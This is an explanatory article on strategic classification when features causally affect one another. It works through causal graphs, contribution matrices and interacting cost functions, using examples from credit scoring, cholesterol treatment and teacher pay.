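# Strategic classification when features causally affect one another: what agents edit and what a principal can incentivise

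## Strategic classification and features that affect one another

Strategic classification is a branch of machine learning that studies what happens when people know how an algorithm scores them and change something about themselves to score better. Lenders score loan applicants, schools score pupils, and doctors score patients for their risk of heart disease. Each score is based on measurable facts about a person, such as income, exam marks or cholesterol, which researchers call features. People can change many features by spending money or time, or by putting up with discomfort. When enough people do so, a rule that predicted well on old records may start to predict badly, because a high value no longer means what it used to. The rule also shapes behaviour, since people put effort into whatever raises their score, whether or not the effort does any good.

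Most models of strategic classification assume that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. In practice, changing one feature often changes others. A better diet lowers cholesterol, and a new credit card changes several entries in a credit report at once. These links can give people an easy way to get a good score that such models would miss, and they can also prevent a change that looked easy from working.

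### A game in two moves

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the field its standard set-up, a game between two players called Jury and Contestant, whom economists would call the principal and the agent. The principal, such as a lender, moves first by publishing a classifier that accepts some combinations of features and rejects the rest. The agent, who is the person being classified, sees the classifier and then decides whether to change any features. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the first mover has to commit but can plan for the other player's reply.

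In this game, an agent receives +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so a rejected agent can gain 2 by becoming accepted. An agent whom the classifier already accepts keeps its features unchanged. A rejected agent finds the lowest-cost change to its features that would get it accepted, and makes that change only if the cost is less than 2.

Their motivating example is the number of books in a child's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If a school used it for admissions, parents would be tempted to buy books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school admits children from homes with at least 100 books, and that a book costs 0.05 in units where admission is worth 2. A family with 70 books needs 30 more, at a cost of 1.5, and buys them. A family with 50 would have to pay 2.5, which is more than admission is worth, so it buys none. The school therefore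 admits every child whose family started with more than 60 books. To admit only children whose families started with more than 100, it could anticipate the purchases and require 140.

Hardt and colleagues thought that keeping the school's rule secret would be a weak defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

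In much of the later work, the rule is linear. The principal gives each feature a weight, multiplies each of the agent's features by its weight, adds up the results, and accepts anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. The list of weights is the scoring rule, usually written *h*.

### The independent-feature model

How an agent replies to a scoring rule depends on the cost function, which gives the price of getting from one set of features to another. Hardt and colleagues allow many kinds, and use a linear one to build intuition. Each feature *i* has a price *p*ᵢ per unit, and the cost of moving from features *x* to features *y* is

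*p*₁(*y*₁ − *x*₁) + *p*₂(*y*₂ − *x*₂) + … , or zero if this sum is negative.

The agent can raise each feature independently at its own cost and lower it at no cost. Because the zero applies to the whole sum, lowering one feature can offset the cost of raising another. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cost function that adds up the cost of each increase and gives no credit for decreases. Its examples include hours of test preparation and tuition fees for a certificate.

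Both papers rely on what may be called the independent-feature model, in which editing one feature leaves all the others unchanged. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, use the term "independently manipulable features" and draw the assumption as a diagram with an arrow from every feature to the decision and no arrows between features.

The two-move game does not require this. A general cost function only has to give the lowest cost of getting from *x* to *y*, and the lowest-cost route may use links between features. But the modeller must already know those links to write down the costs. In practice, the simple linear form leaves them out.

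Suppose a person has one credit card, six years old, with a $5,000 limit and a $3,000 balance. Their credit utilisation, the balance divided by the limit, is 60%. If they open a second card with the same limit and never use it, their utilisation falls to 30% because their total limit doubles. In the independent-feature model, only the number of accounts changes, and the person would have to pay off $1,500 of debt to halve their utilisation.

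In reality, the new card by itself halves utilisation to 30%, cuts the average age of the accounts from six years to three, and adds a lender's inquiry to the record. All of these enter the FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the United States. According to Experian's *Does Opening a New Credit Card Improve Your Credit Score?*, the category that includes utilisation makes up 30% of the score and the length of credit history 15%, while an inquiry typically lowers the score by fewer than five points. The company behind the score similarly explains in myFICO's *What is New Credit?* that a new card can lower the score at first and can raise it over time if the holder leaves it unused. So the net effect of opening a card depends on changes that the person did not make directly.

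An edit is a change that the agent makes directly and spends resources on, here opening the card. A spillover is a change in another feature that results from an edit, here the fall in utilisation and in average age.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is the usual way to represent such links. It has one point for each feature and an arrow from feature *i* to feature *j* whenever changing *i* changes *j*. Each arrow has a weight, which is the change in *j* per unit change in *i*. The weight is negative if increasing *i* lowers *j*, as when healthier eating lowers cholesterol.

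Behind the arrows stand equations. In an example from Plečko and colleagues, a lender grants a cash loan to anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1, in some unit of money, and people who earn more also spend more:

spending = *b* × income + everything else that affects spending.

This is a linear structural equation. It describes how spending comes about, so it works in one direction only. If income rises by one unit, spending rises by *b*. If spending rises for some other reason, income does not change, even though one can rearrange the equation to solve for income.

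An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 has a gap of 0.5, and the lender rejects the application. Under the independent-feature model, earning another 0.5 would be enough. But if *b* is 0.5, half of any extra income goes on extra spending, so the applicant has to earn a full unit more. In general, the required raise is 0.5/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 1 or more, no raise is large enough, so advice to earn more doesn't help this applicant.

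In causal modeling, an intervention is a change imposed from outside. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) defines it as a modification of the structural equations, for instance replacing the equation for one feature with a fixed value and leaving the others as they were. Features downstream of the intervention therefore respond to it, and features upstream do not. For example, a cholesterol pill does not change a patient's diet, which affects cholesterol.

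Models with linked features often let the agent add some amount to a feature while the feature's own equation stays in force, as in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). This can give a different result from fixing the feature at a set value when someone edits two linked features at once. Suppose a pill lowers a patient's cholesterol by 20 points and a new diet lowers it by 10. With additive edits, cholesterol falls by 30 points. If the pill fixed cholesterol at a set value, the diet would have no effect on it.

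Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, work with graphs of this kind and make two common simplifying assumptions. The graph has no loops, so an effect never travels back to the feature where it started, and every arrow has a constant weight. (Where arrows form chains, a table called the contribution matrix collects the total effects.)

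Constant weights are a rough approximation. The same new $5,000 credit limit takes 30 percentage points off utilisation for the person above, but only 5 for someone who starts at 10% on an equal limit. A single weight on the arrow from diet to cholesterol would not capture differences between people either. *Impact of a whole food, plant-based diet on LDL-cholesterol* is a trial in adults with an inherited tendency to high LDL cholesterol. Four weeks on a plant-based diet left their LDL 17.9% lower on average than the comparison diet did, but LDL fell by at least 30% in five participants and rose in another five.

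### Improvement, gaming and desirability

The graph so far contains only features, but the principal usually cares about an outcome beyond them, such as whether the borrower will repay or the patient will have a heart attack. In Hardt and colleagues' game, no edit can affect this outcome. Buying books, for example, does not make a child more able. The principal aims to classify people by the features they had before they reacted.

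That is a second simplification, separate from the assumption that features are independent, and a model can drop one and keep the other. Shrivastava and colleagues, for example, let agents become better qualified through their edits but have them edit one feature at a time, with no effect on the others. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, divide features into causal ones, which affect the outcome, and correlative ones, which only correlate with it. If there are no causal features, their problem reduces to the standard one.

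Miller and colleagues use the same idea to distinguish improvement from gaming. An agent improves when its response to the rule improves both the prediction and the true outcome, and games when its response improves only the prediction. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who start contributing in response are improving. If good programmers simply tend to contribute, those applicants are gaming. The company's data could look much alike in the two cases, since skill and contributions are correlated in both. Miller and colleagues also give a formal measure of improvement across a population.

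Whether an edit counts as gaming depends on everything it affects, including other features. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay. In its example, income affects repayment, whereas education might predict repayment only because both reflect a person's social background. Studying for a degree to please the bank would then be gaming. But a degree may well raise income and so improve repayment.

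Efthymiou and colleagues call a feature desirable if the principal wants agents to edit it directly, and undesirable otherwise. In their example, a doctor wants patients to lower their cholesterol by eating better rather than by taking statins, the standard cholesterol-lowering drugs. Cholesterol is then an undesirable feature, even though editing it directly with statins helps patients.

Cholesterol-lowering drugs have well-established benefits. Karungi, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention*, pooled 17 randomised trials of these drugs, most of them statins, with 105,879 participants, and looked at heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease. Lowering LDL by 1 mmol/L cut the risk of such an event by 36% in populations where about 1% of untreated people had one each year, and by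 13% where the yearly rate was 3%. A patient who takes one of these drugs to get a better risk score is therefore improving, by any reasonable definition.

A doctor might still prefer the diet because it seems to affect the heart through more than one causal path. The review *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* describes a large trial in which Mediterranean diets reduced cardiovascular events although cholesterol changed only modestly. Efthymiou and colleagues mention another reason, that the drugs may have significant side effects, but this now looks weaker than it did. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2026) reviewed the evidence from double-blind trials in *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*. According to UW Medicine's summary, *Statin side effect warnings overstate the risks, study reports* (2026), the review found that statins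 do not raise the risk of 62 of the 66 side effects on their labels.

Official advice partly supports the doctor's order of preference. In the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026), the chair of the writing committee describes healthy habits as the first step, with medication to follow if they don't bring the numbers down. The guideline keeps statins as the foundation of drug treatment and favours starting them earlier than doctors would have ten years ago. For a high-risk patient, a doctor could reasonably class the pill as desirable too. The principal has to decide which changes are desirable, because data on causes and effects can't settle that question.

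### What will the agent edit, and what can the principal bring about?

An agent who wants to pass does not care about any of these distinctions. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) starts from the observation that people typically turn to dishonest actions when these are easier than genuine effort. Likewise, an agent will typically take a pill if that is easier than dieting. Which features will the agent edit, and by how much, given a scoring rule, the costs of editing and the causal graph?

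The principal has to choose a rule that encourages the efforts it wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that this would be easy if the principal could observe people's efforts, since it could then reward exactly those it wanted. Usually it sees only features. A teacher, for example, sees marks on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. The teacher can only choose how much each mark counts.

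A doctor who sees only a patient's cholesterol reading cannot tell whether diet or a statin lowered it, so any points for a lower reading go equally to patients who diet and patients who take the drug. *Novel Approaches to Lipid Management* reports that a strict diet of plant sterols, fibre, soy protein and almonds lowered LDL by 28–30% within four weeks, about as much as a low dose of a statin. The general question is whether any scoring rule would lead agents to choose the behaviour the principal wants, given what the principal can observe and how the features affect one another.

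## Computing how one edit spreads to other features

To predict which features an agent will edit, we need to know how much each possible edit would change all the other features. Each arrow in a causal graph gives one direct effect, and a little matrix algebra combines these into total effects.

Consider a patient with three features: the quality of their diet on some scale, the kilograms of body fat they have lost, and the number of points by which their cholesterol has fallen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eating one unit better makes the patient lose 0.5 kg of fat and also lowers cholesterol directly by 0.2 points. Each kilogram of fat lost lowers cholesterol by another 0.4 points. The three arrows fit in a table:

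| Effect of ↓ on → | 1. Diet | 2. Fat lost | 3. Cholesterol fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diet | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2. Fat lost | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3. Cholesterol fall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table is the weighted adjacency matrix, *A*. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the weight of the arrow from feature *i* to feature *j*, or zero if there is no arrow. The matrix contains only direct effects.

### Adding up the paths

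If the patient improves their diet by one unit, cholesterol falls by 0.2 points through the direct arrow. The patient also loses 0.5 kg of fat, which lowers cholesterol by another 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, for a total drop of 0.4 points.

Weights multiply along a path because each arrow scales the amount that the previous arrow produced. Multiplying kilograms per unit of diet by points per kilogram also gives the right units, points per unit of diet. Effects add across paths because the equation for cholesterol is linear, so it sums the contributions from each cause.

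The contribution matrix, *C*, contains these totals. Efthymiou and colleagues define its entry (*i*, *j*) as the sum of the weights of all paths from *i* to *j*, and put 1 on the diagonal because a unit edit to a feature changes that feature by one unit. For the patient, *C* is:

| Total effect of ↓ on → | 1. Diet | 2. Fat lost | 3. Cholesterol fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
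| 2. Fat lost | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3. Cholesterol fall | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical. With 20 features in a fixed order and an arrow from each one to every later one, 262,144 paths lead from the first feature to the last. Matrix multiplication does the listing automatically. The entry (*i*, *j*) of *A*² takes every feature *n* that could lie between *i* and *j*, multiplies the weight from *i* to *n* by the weight from *n* to *j*, and adds up the results. It therefore gives the total effect of all paths with exactly two arrows. In the patient's case, *A*² has a single non-zero entry, the 0.2 that runs from diet through body fat to cholesterol. In the same way, *A*³ covers paths with three arrows, and so on. Adding everything up gives

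*C* = *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … ,

where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

If the graph has no loops, a path through *d* features has at most *d* − 1 arrows, so *A*ᵈ and all higher powers are zero and the sum is finite. Multiplying the sum by (*I* − *A*) cancels every term except *I*, so *C* is the inverse of (*I* − *A*), which numerical software can compute in one step.

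Avasarala and colleagues reach the same formula from the structural equations. Before the edit, the features satisfy *x* = *A*ᵀ*x* + *u*, where *u* stands for everything outside the graph and the superscript T means that rows and columns swap places. After an edit *e*, they satisfy *x*′ = *A*ᵀ*x*′ + *u* + *e*. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Δ*x* = *A*ᵀΔ*x* + *e*, and therefore Δ*x* = *C*ᵀ*e*.

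The first equation splits the change in each feature into the part passed on by its causes and the part the agent adds directly. The background term *u* does not appear, so in this model the same edit has the same effect on everyone, whatever their starting features. If the patient improves their diet by 2 units and also takes a pill that lowers cholesterol by 10 points, they lose 1 kg of fat and their cholesterol falls by 10.8 points.

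Rearranging the first equation gives *e* = Δ*x* − *A*ᵀΔ*x*, which recovers the edits from the changes. Suppose this patient's diet improves by 2 units, their fat falls by 1 kg and their cholesterol falls by 10.8 points. Diet and fat loss explain only 0.8 points of the fall in cholesterol, so the other 10 must have come from a direct edit, provided that the weights are right and nothing outside the graph changed in the meantime.

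Without this calculation, it is easy to mistake a spillover for an edit. Avasarala and colleagues generated data on loan applicants from a set of structural equations in which one unit of education raises income by 0.5 and one unit of income raises savings by 1.5. One unit of education therefore raises savings by 0.75, more than it raises income. In one experiment, applicants could not edit savings directly, but savings still changed substantially because applicants edited other features that affect savings.

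### Shifts and hard interventions

The formula Δ*x* = *C*ᵀ*e* assumes that edits are additive. An additive edit is called a shift, and an edit that fixes a feature at a set value is called a hard intervention.

*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026), a study of how much effort rejected mortgage applicants need to win approval, formalises the difference between a shift and a hard intervention. A shift leaves every arrow in the causal graph in place, so the original contribution matrix still works. A hard intervention deletes every arrow into the feature, so when an agent makes hard interventions on several features at once, a new matrix has to be computed for that set of features.

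If the patient changes only their diet, the choice makes no difference, because diet has no causes in this graph. But suppose the patient is frail and must not lose body fat, so they improve their diet by one unit and hold their fat constant. Holding fat constant removes the arrow from diet to fat and leaves only the direct path from diet to cholesterol, so cholesterol falls by 0.2 points instead of 0.4.

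Shifts can describe the same behaviour. The better diet would take off 0.5 kg, so the patient has to eat enough extra to put 0.5 kg back on. The edits are +1 to diet and −0.5 to fat lost, and the formula again gives a fall of 0.2 points. This version shows that holding a feature still takes effort. If each unit of editing has a cost of 1 and the costs add up (in practice they may interact), the total cost is 1.5 instead of 1, and the patient gets half the benefit. A model that based the cost of hard interventions on how far each feature moved would assign no cost to the second edit, since body fat has not moved.

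Holding a feature still can also help the agent. In the loan example from Plečko and colleagues, an applicant who edits only income has to earn one unit more, because half of it goes on extra spending. They could also qualify by earning 0.5 more and keeping spending where it was, which means giving up the 0.25 of extra spending that would normally follow. A model that allowed only edits to income would leave out this second option.

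Whether an edit is better described as a shift or a hard intervention depends on how it works. A statin at a fixed dose is close to a shift, because diet still affects cholesterol. If a doctor keeps adjusting the dose until cholesterol reaches a target, the treatment is closer to a hard intervention, and a better diet would lower the dose rather than the cholesterol. Efthymiou and colleagues, Avasarala and colleagues, and Fang and colleagues all model the agent's edits as shifts, which keeps the algebra simple because one matrix covers every combination of edits.

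### Starting from actions

So far, every edit has been to a feature, but many real actions change several features together without any of those features causing the others. For example, opening a credit card raises both the number of accounts and the total credit limit. The higher limit is what lowers credit utilisation, so an arrow from the number of accounts to utilisation would be misleading. The second $5,000 card in the earlier example cut utilisation from 60% to 30%, but a $500 card would cut it only to about 55%, even though both add one account.

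Kleinberg and Raghavan use a more general encoding, the effort graph, in order to prove which kinds of effort a scoring rule can bring about. It has actions on one side and observed features on the other, with weighted arrows from actions to features. Each feature depends on the weighted sum of the efforts that feed into it, and the model allows diminishing returns. The classroom example could look like this, with invented numbers:

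| Marks gained per hour of ↓ | Test | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 4 | 0 |
| Copying homework answers | 0 | 5 |

A causal graph between features can produce the same table. In this graph, knowledge is a third feature, which the teacher can't see, with an arrow of weight 3 to the test mark and one of weight 2 to the homework mark. An hour of studying adds one unit of knowledge. Cheating and copying edit the marks directly. Cheating takes a quarter of an hour per test mark, and copying takes a fifth of an hour per homework mark.

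In general, each row of *C* becomes the action of editing the corresponding feature directly. The columns for unobserved features drop out because the principal never sees those features change, but their rows stay because the agent can still edit them. If the effects are linear and nonnegative, the resulting matrix is a special case of the effort graph.

The restricted matrix is enough to predict what the principal will observe from any set of edits, but it doesn't identify the causal graph. Suppose a doctor sees only the patient's cholesterol. The remaining column of *C* has entries 0.4 for diet, 0.4 for fat loss and 1 for a direct edit. The column would be the same if diet had no effect on body fat and lowered cholesterol directly by 0.4. In that case, the frail patient could get the full benefit of the diet without eating extra. The full matrix does identify the graph, since *A* = *I*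 − *C*⁻¹.

Thinking in terms of actions also helps avoid counting one action as two. A mortgage applicant who borrows less lowers both the loan balance and the ratio of the loan to the value of the home. To keep their model from treating these as separate options, Fang and colleagues made direct edits to the ratio prohibitively difficult. In the causal version of their model, editing the balance can still change the ratio. An effort graph would have a single action, borrowing less, with an arrow to each feature.

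### Errors to check for

Papers in this area use different conventions, so combining a formula from one with a matrix from another can reverse the direction of every effect.

| Paper | Entry (*i*, *j*) of the table of direct effects | Net feature change | Contribution matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efthymiou and colleagues | effect of *i* on *j* | *C*ᵀ*e* | *C* |
| Avasarala and colleagues | effect of *i* on *j* | *G*ₓᵀ*a* | *G*ₓ (*C* is the cost matrix) |
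| Fang and colleagues | effect of *j* on *i* | *Pξ* | *P* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ |

Using *C* instead of *C*ᵀ for the patient would imply that a better diet changes nothing else and that a cholesterol pill improves the patient's diet by 0.4 units. A quick test is to edit a feature with no outgoing arrows and confirm that no other feature changes.

The 1s on the diagonal of *C* are also easy to forget. In one appendix proof, Efthymiou and colleagues set the whole row to zero for features with no outgoing arrows, although their own definition has each such feature contributing 1 to itself. Their result still holds because it concerns only how the contributions vary together, and replacing a constant 1 with a constant 0 doesn't affect that. But an agent model with this error would wrongly predict that nobody gains by taking a cholesterol pill.

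A more serious slip appears in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025), a paper on giving different groups equal incentives to make desirable changes. It defines the weight of a path as the sum of the weights along it, and the July 2026 version still has this definition. For the patient, this would give 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the path through body fat and 1.1 for the total effect of diet on cholesterol, nearly three times the correct 0.4. It would also add kilograms per unit of diet to points per kilogram. The same definition lists paths from *i* to *j*, but the paper's formula for the new features, *x* + *C*x*ₑ*, needs paths from *j* to *i*. Neither error affects the paper's theoretical bounds, which take *C* as given. Anyone computing *C* from a graph should multiply the weights along each path, and check whether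 a newer version has corrected the definition.

If the graph has loops, the finite sum that works for graphs without loops misses part of an edit's effect. Suppose that exercise makes people fitter and that fitter people exercise more, with a weight of 0.5 each way. One extra unit of exercise then leads to another 0.25, then another 0.0625, and so on, for a total of about 1.33. The inverse of (*I* − *A*) gives this total, but the finite sum stops at *A* in a graph with two features and gives 1.

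If the weights were 2 and 1, each trip round the loop would double the effect, and the total would grow without limit. The inverse still exists and gives −1. Software would return this number without warning, so it is worth checking for loops first. There are no loops if the features can be listed in an order where every arrow points forwards. Modellers can often remove a loop by giving the features dates, so that exercise in March affects fitness in April, which affects exercise in May.

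Finally, *C* depends on where the agent starts if the links are not linear, as with credit utilisation. For the person in the credit-card example, utilisation at first falls at a rate of 12 percentage points per $1,000 of extra limit. Applying this rate to the whole $5,000 of the new card gives a fall of 60 points, to zero, but the person still owes $3,000 and the actual fall is 30 points. The effect of an edit on the outcome can also depend on the starting point. In the loan data of Avasarala and colleagues, the outcome depends partly on income multiplied by savings, so the effect of saving more depends on the applicant's income. A matrix of local rates can still work for small edits if the modeller computes it separately for people with different starting points. For large edits, putting the new values into the original equations is safer.

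## Interactions in the cost of editing

Much of the literature models dependence between features through the agent's costs instead of a causal graph. Changing two features together can then cost either more or less than the total cost of changing each separately. In a causal graph, dependence means that changing one feature changes another.

In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) use a cost function of this kind to study Medicare Advantage, a US programme in which the government pays private insurers more for patients with worse risk scores. Insurers pay contractors to search patients' charts for diagnoses to add. Finding two diagnoses in one search could well cost little more than finding one, although neither causes the other.

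The usual way to write such a cost is quadratic. If an agent changes one feature by *a* and another by *b*, the cost is

½*M*₁₁*a*² + ½*M*₂₂*b*² + *M*₁₂*ab*.

The first two terms are the costs of making each change separately, and the third is the interaction. If *M*₁₂ is negative, raising both features together costs less than the sum of the separate costs, and the features are complements. If *M*₁₂ is positive, raising both costs more than that sum, and they are substitutes. The effect on cost reverses if the agent raises one feature and lowers the other. With more features, the coefficients form a symmetric matrix *M*, and a set of changes Δ*x* costs ½Δ*x*ᵀ*M*Δ*x*. In the independent-feature model, *M* is diagonal.

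### Paying teachers for test results

The idea comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an agent who divides effort among several tasks while the principal pays for measured performance. One example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking even without a bonus.

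Suppose that the tests measure basic skills without error. The best bonus per unit of basic skills is then

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *M*₁₂/*M*₂₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, and the *M*s describe the teacher's costs. If *B*₁, *B*₂ and *M*₂₂ are all 1, the best bonus is 1 without an interaction, 1.5 if *M*₁₂ is −0.5, and 0.5 if *M*₁₂ is +0.5. With complements, a bonus for basic skills also makes it easier to teach thinking, so the principal should pay more. With substitutes, the bonus draws effort away from thinking. If the tests are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero in all three cases.

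In the extreme case, the teacher cares only about the total time spent, not how it is split between the two tasks. Any bonus for test scores would then lead the teacher to spend all of that time on test preparation. If the principal wants some time spent on both tasks, its best option is a fixed wage, even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

### The Mahalanobis cost

*Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2020) uses interacting costs in strategic classification. The cost of changing features by Δ*x* is the Mahalanobis norm, √(Δ*x*ᵀ*M*Δ*x*), which works like ordinary distance except that changes of the same size cost more in some directions than in others.

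Under a linear rule *h*, an agent who falls short of the pass mark by α changes its features in the direction *M*⁻¹*h* until it reaches the mark. The cost is α/√(*h*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*h*), and the agent goes ahead if this is at most 2, the value of being accepted. Suppose there are two features, each with a weight of 1 in the rule and a 1 on the diagonal of *M*:

| Interaction *M*₁₂ | Cost of closing a shortfall of 1 | Largest shortfall worth closing |
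|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 2.83 |
| +0.5 | 0.87 | 2.31 |

If the rule scores only one of the two features, an interaction of either sign lowers the cost of passing, here from 1 to 0.87, because the agent can move the unscored feature in whichever direction helps. The agent raises that feature if the two are complements and lets it fall if they are substitutes, as when a teacher gives up lessons in thinking. Chen and colleagues prove a related general result: for any cost matrix and any non-trivial linear rule, adjusting the interaction between some pair of features would lower the cost of passing for everyone. An auditor who leaves out interactions may therefore overestimate how hard it is to pass.

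Chen and colleagues distinguish improvable features, which affect the true outcome, from manipulable ones, which do not. They allow interactions within each group but none between the two groups, so *M* consists of two separate blocks. This makes it easy to calculate how an agent would respond if it could only improve or only manipulate. But it also means a rule that scores only manipulable features can never lead anyone to improve. Their experiments leave out all interactions, even those within a group.

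### Improvement from scoring a non-causal feature

An example from Miller and colleagues shows what the block structure rules out. A feature *X* raises the true outcome *Y*, which in turn raises a second feature *Z*, with a weight of 1 on each arrow. The principal scores only *Z*, which has no effect on *Y*.

For example, suppose an employer scores applicants on a coding test. *X* is practice, *Y* is skill and *Z* is the test score. Practice makes applicants more skilled, and skill raises their score. Applicants can also raise their score by memorising answers, without becoming more skilled.

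The agent maximises its score minus ½Δ*x*ᵀ*M*Δ*x*, which gives Δ*x* = *M*⁻¹*h*. Miller and colleagues consider matrices with a determinant of 1, for which the agent changes *X* by −*M*₁₂ and *Z* by *M*₁₁. The outcome changes by as much as *X* does. Here are the results for three such matrices:

| Rows of *M* | Change in practice (*X*) | Change in test score (*Z*) | Change in skill (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
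| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| (2, −1) and (−1, 1) | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 1) | −1 | +2 | −1 |

With the first matrix, the identity, applicants only game the test. With the second, raising the score by 2 would cost 2 and one unit of practice would cost 1 if done separately, but doing both together reduces the total cost from 3 to 1. The applicant therefore gains 2 − 1 = 1. Without practice, the best they could do is raise the score by 1 at a cost of ½, for a gain of ½. With the third, practice and test scores are substitutes, and the same scoring rule makes applicants less skilled.

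Whether applicants improve here depends entirely on the off-diagonal entry, which would be zero under Chen and colleagues' block structure. So it isn't enough to check whether a rule uses features that affect the outcome.

### Turning links into a cost matrix

A matrix like the second one might come from a causal link between features, such as practice raising the test score. In the agent model of Miller and colleagues, the score depends on the features after the agent's listed changes, so any help that practice gives to the test score has to be included in the cost.

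Suppose that the agent pays only for its direct edits *e*, and that these do not interact, so that their cost is ½*e*ᵀ*e*. With contribution matrix *C*, the net change in features is Δ*x* = *C*ᵀ*e*, so *e* = (*C*ᵀ)⁻¹Δ*x*. Substituting this into the cost gives

½*e*ᵀ*e* = ½Δ*x*ᵀ(*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹Δ*x*.

Separate quadratic costs on edits, combined with spillovers, are therefore equivalent to an interacting cost on net changes, with *M* = (*C*ᵀ*C*)⁻¹.

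In the coding example, each unit of practice raises the test score by 1 through skill. *C* therefore has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), *C*ᵀ*C* has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). This inverse is the same matrix under which applicants improved. The applicant practises by one unit and memorises one point's worth of answers, each at a cost of ½. The score rises by 2, with one point from memorising and one from practice.

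In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly redefine the agent's choice variables so that each effort corresponds to one measured result.

If edits to different features have different prices, put the prices on the diagonal of a matrix *D*, so that the cost of the edits is ½*e*ᵀ*De*. Since *C*⁻¹ = *I* − *A*, where *A* contains the direct effects, the matrix on net changes is

*M* = (*I* − *A*)*D*(*I* − *A*)ᵀ.

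For the patient in the earlier example, with all prices equal to 1, this gives:

| *M* | Diet | Fat lost | Cholesterol fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 1.29 | −0.42 | −0.20 |
| Fat lost | −0.42 | 1.16 | −0.40 |
| Cholesterol fall | −0.20 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

Features become complements when improving one also improves the other. Each off-diagonal entry of *M* describes how the costs of moving two features interact while all the others stay fixed, so it also depends on any features they both affect. The link from diet to fat loss has a weight of 0.5, but the entry is −0.42 rather than −0.5, because diet and fat loss both lower cholesterol, which adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. To improve both without changing cholesterol, the patient would have to cancel out two spillovers at once. For the same reason, two features with no link between them can look like substitutes if they both raise a third.

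### What the cost matrix leaves out

The equivalence shows that the two accounts can predict the same changes in features, but they are not interchangeable, because many combinations of causal links and editing costs give the same *M*.

For example, suppose the arrow ran from *Z* to *X* with a weight of ½, and the cost coefficients were 2 for editing *X* and ½ for editing *Z*. This again gives the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). If the principal scores only *Z*, the agent again raises *X* by 1 and *Z* by 2. But it now edits only *Z*, whereas it split its effort equally between the two features when the arrow ran from *X* to *Z*. If the principal wants agents to work on *X*, half of their effort is desirable when the arrow runs from *X* to *Z*, but none of it is when the arrow is reversed.

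Whether a model counts effort or net change therefore affects how we judge behaviour as well as how we predict it. In their work on desirable effort, Efthymiou and colleagues apply both cost and desirability to direct edits, whereas Chen and colleagues and Miller and colleagues apply cost to changes in features. Even when the link runs from *X* to *Z*, *X* accounts for half of the applicant's edits but only a third of the total change. Used as a cost on net changes, the identity matrix predicts that applicants only memorise answers, but used as a cost on edits, with the link in place, it predicts that they also practise.

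The accounts also differ when a causal link disappears. Suppose the employer switches to a test whose questions and answers are public, so that skill no longer affects the score. In the causal account, *C* becomes the identity, and so does *M*. Applicants stop practising and only memorise. A modeller who treated the original *M* as a fixed fact about applicants would wrongly predict that they keep practising.

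Some interactions do come from shared costs, as with the chart searches, or with a course that sells practice and model answers as a package. These interactions would remain after the change of test. Causal links are best put in the graph, and shared costs in a cost matrix for edits. The paper by Efthymiou and colleagues on equal incentives for different groups allows for both. If *K* is the cost matrix, an agent who knows the rule will change its features by *C*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*Ch*. A principal who sees only the changes in features can learn at most the product *C*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*C*, and so cannot tell how much of an interaction comes from causal links and how much from shared costs.

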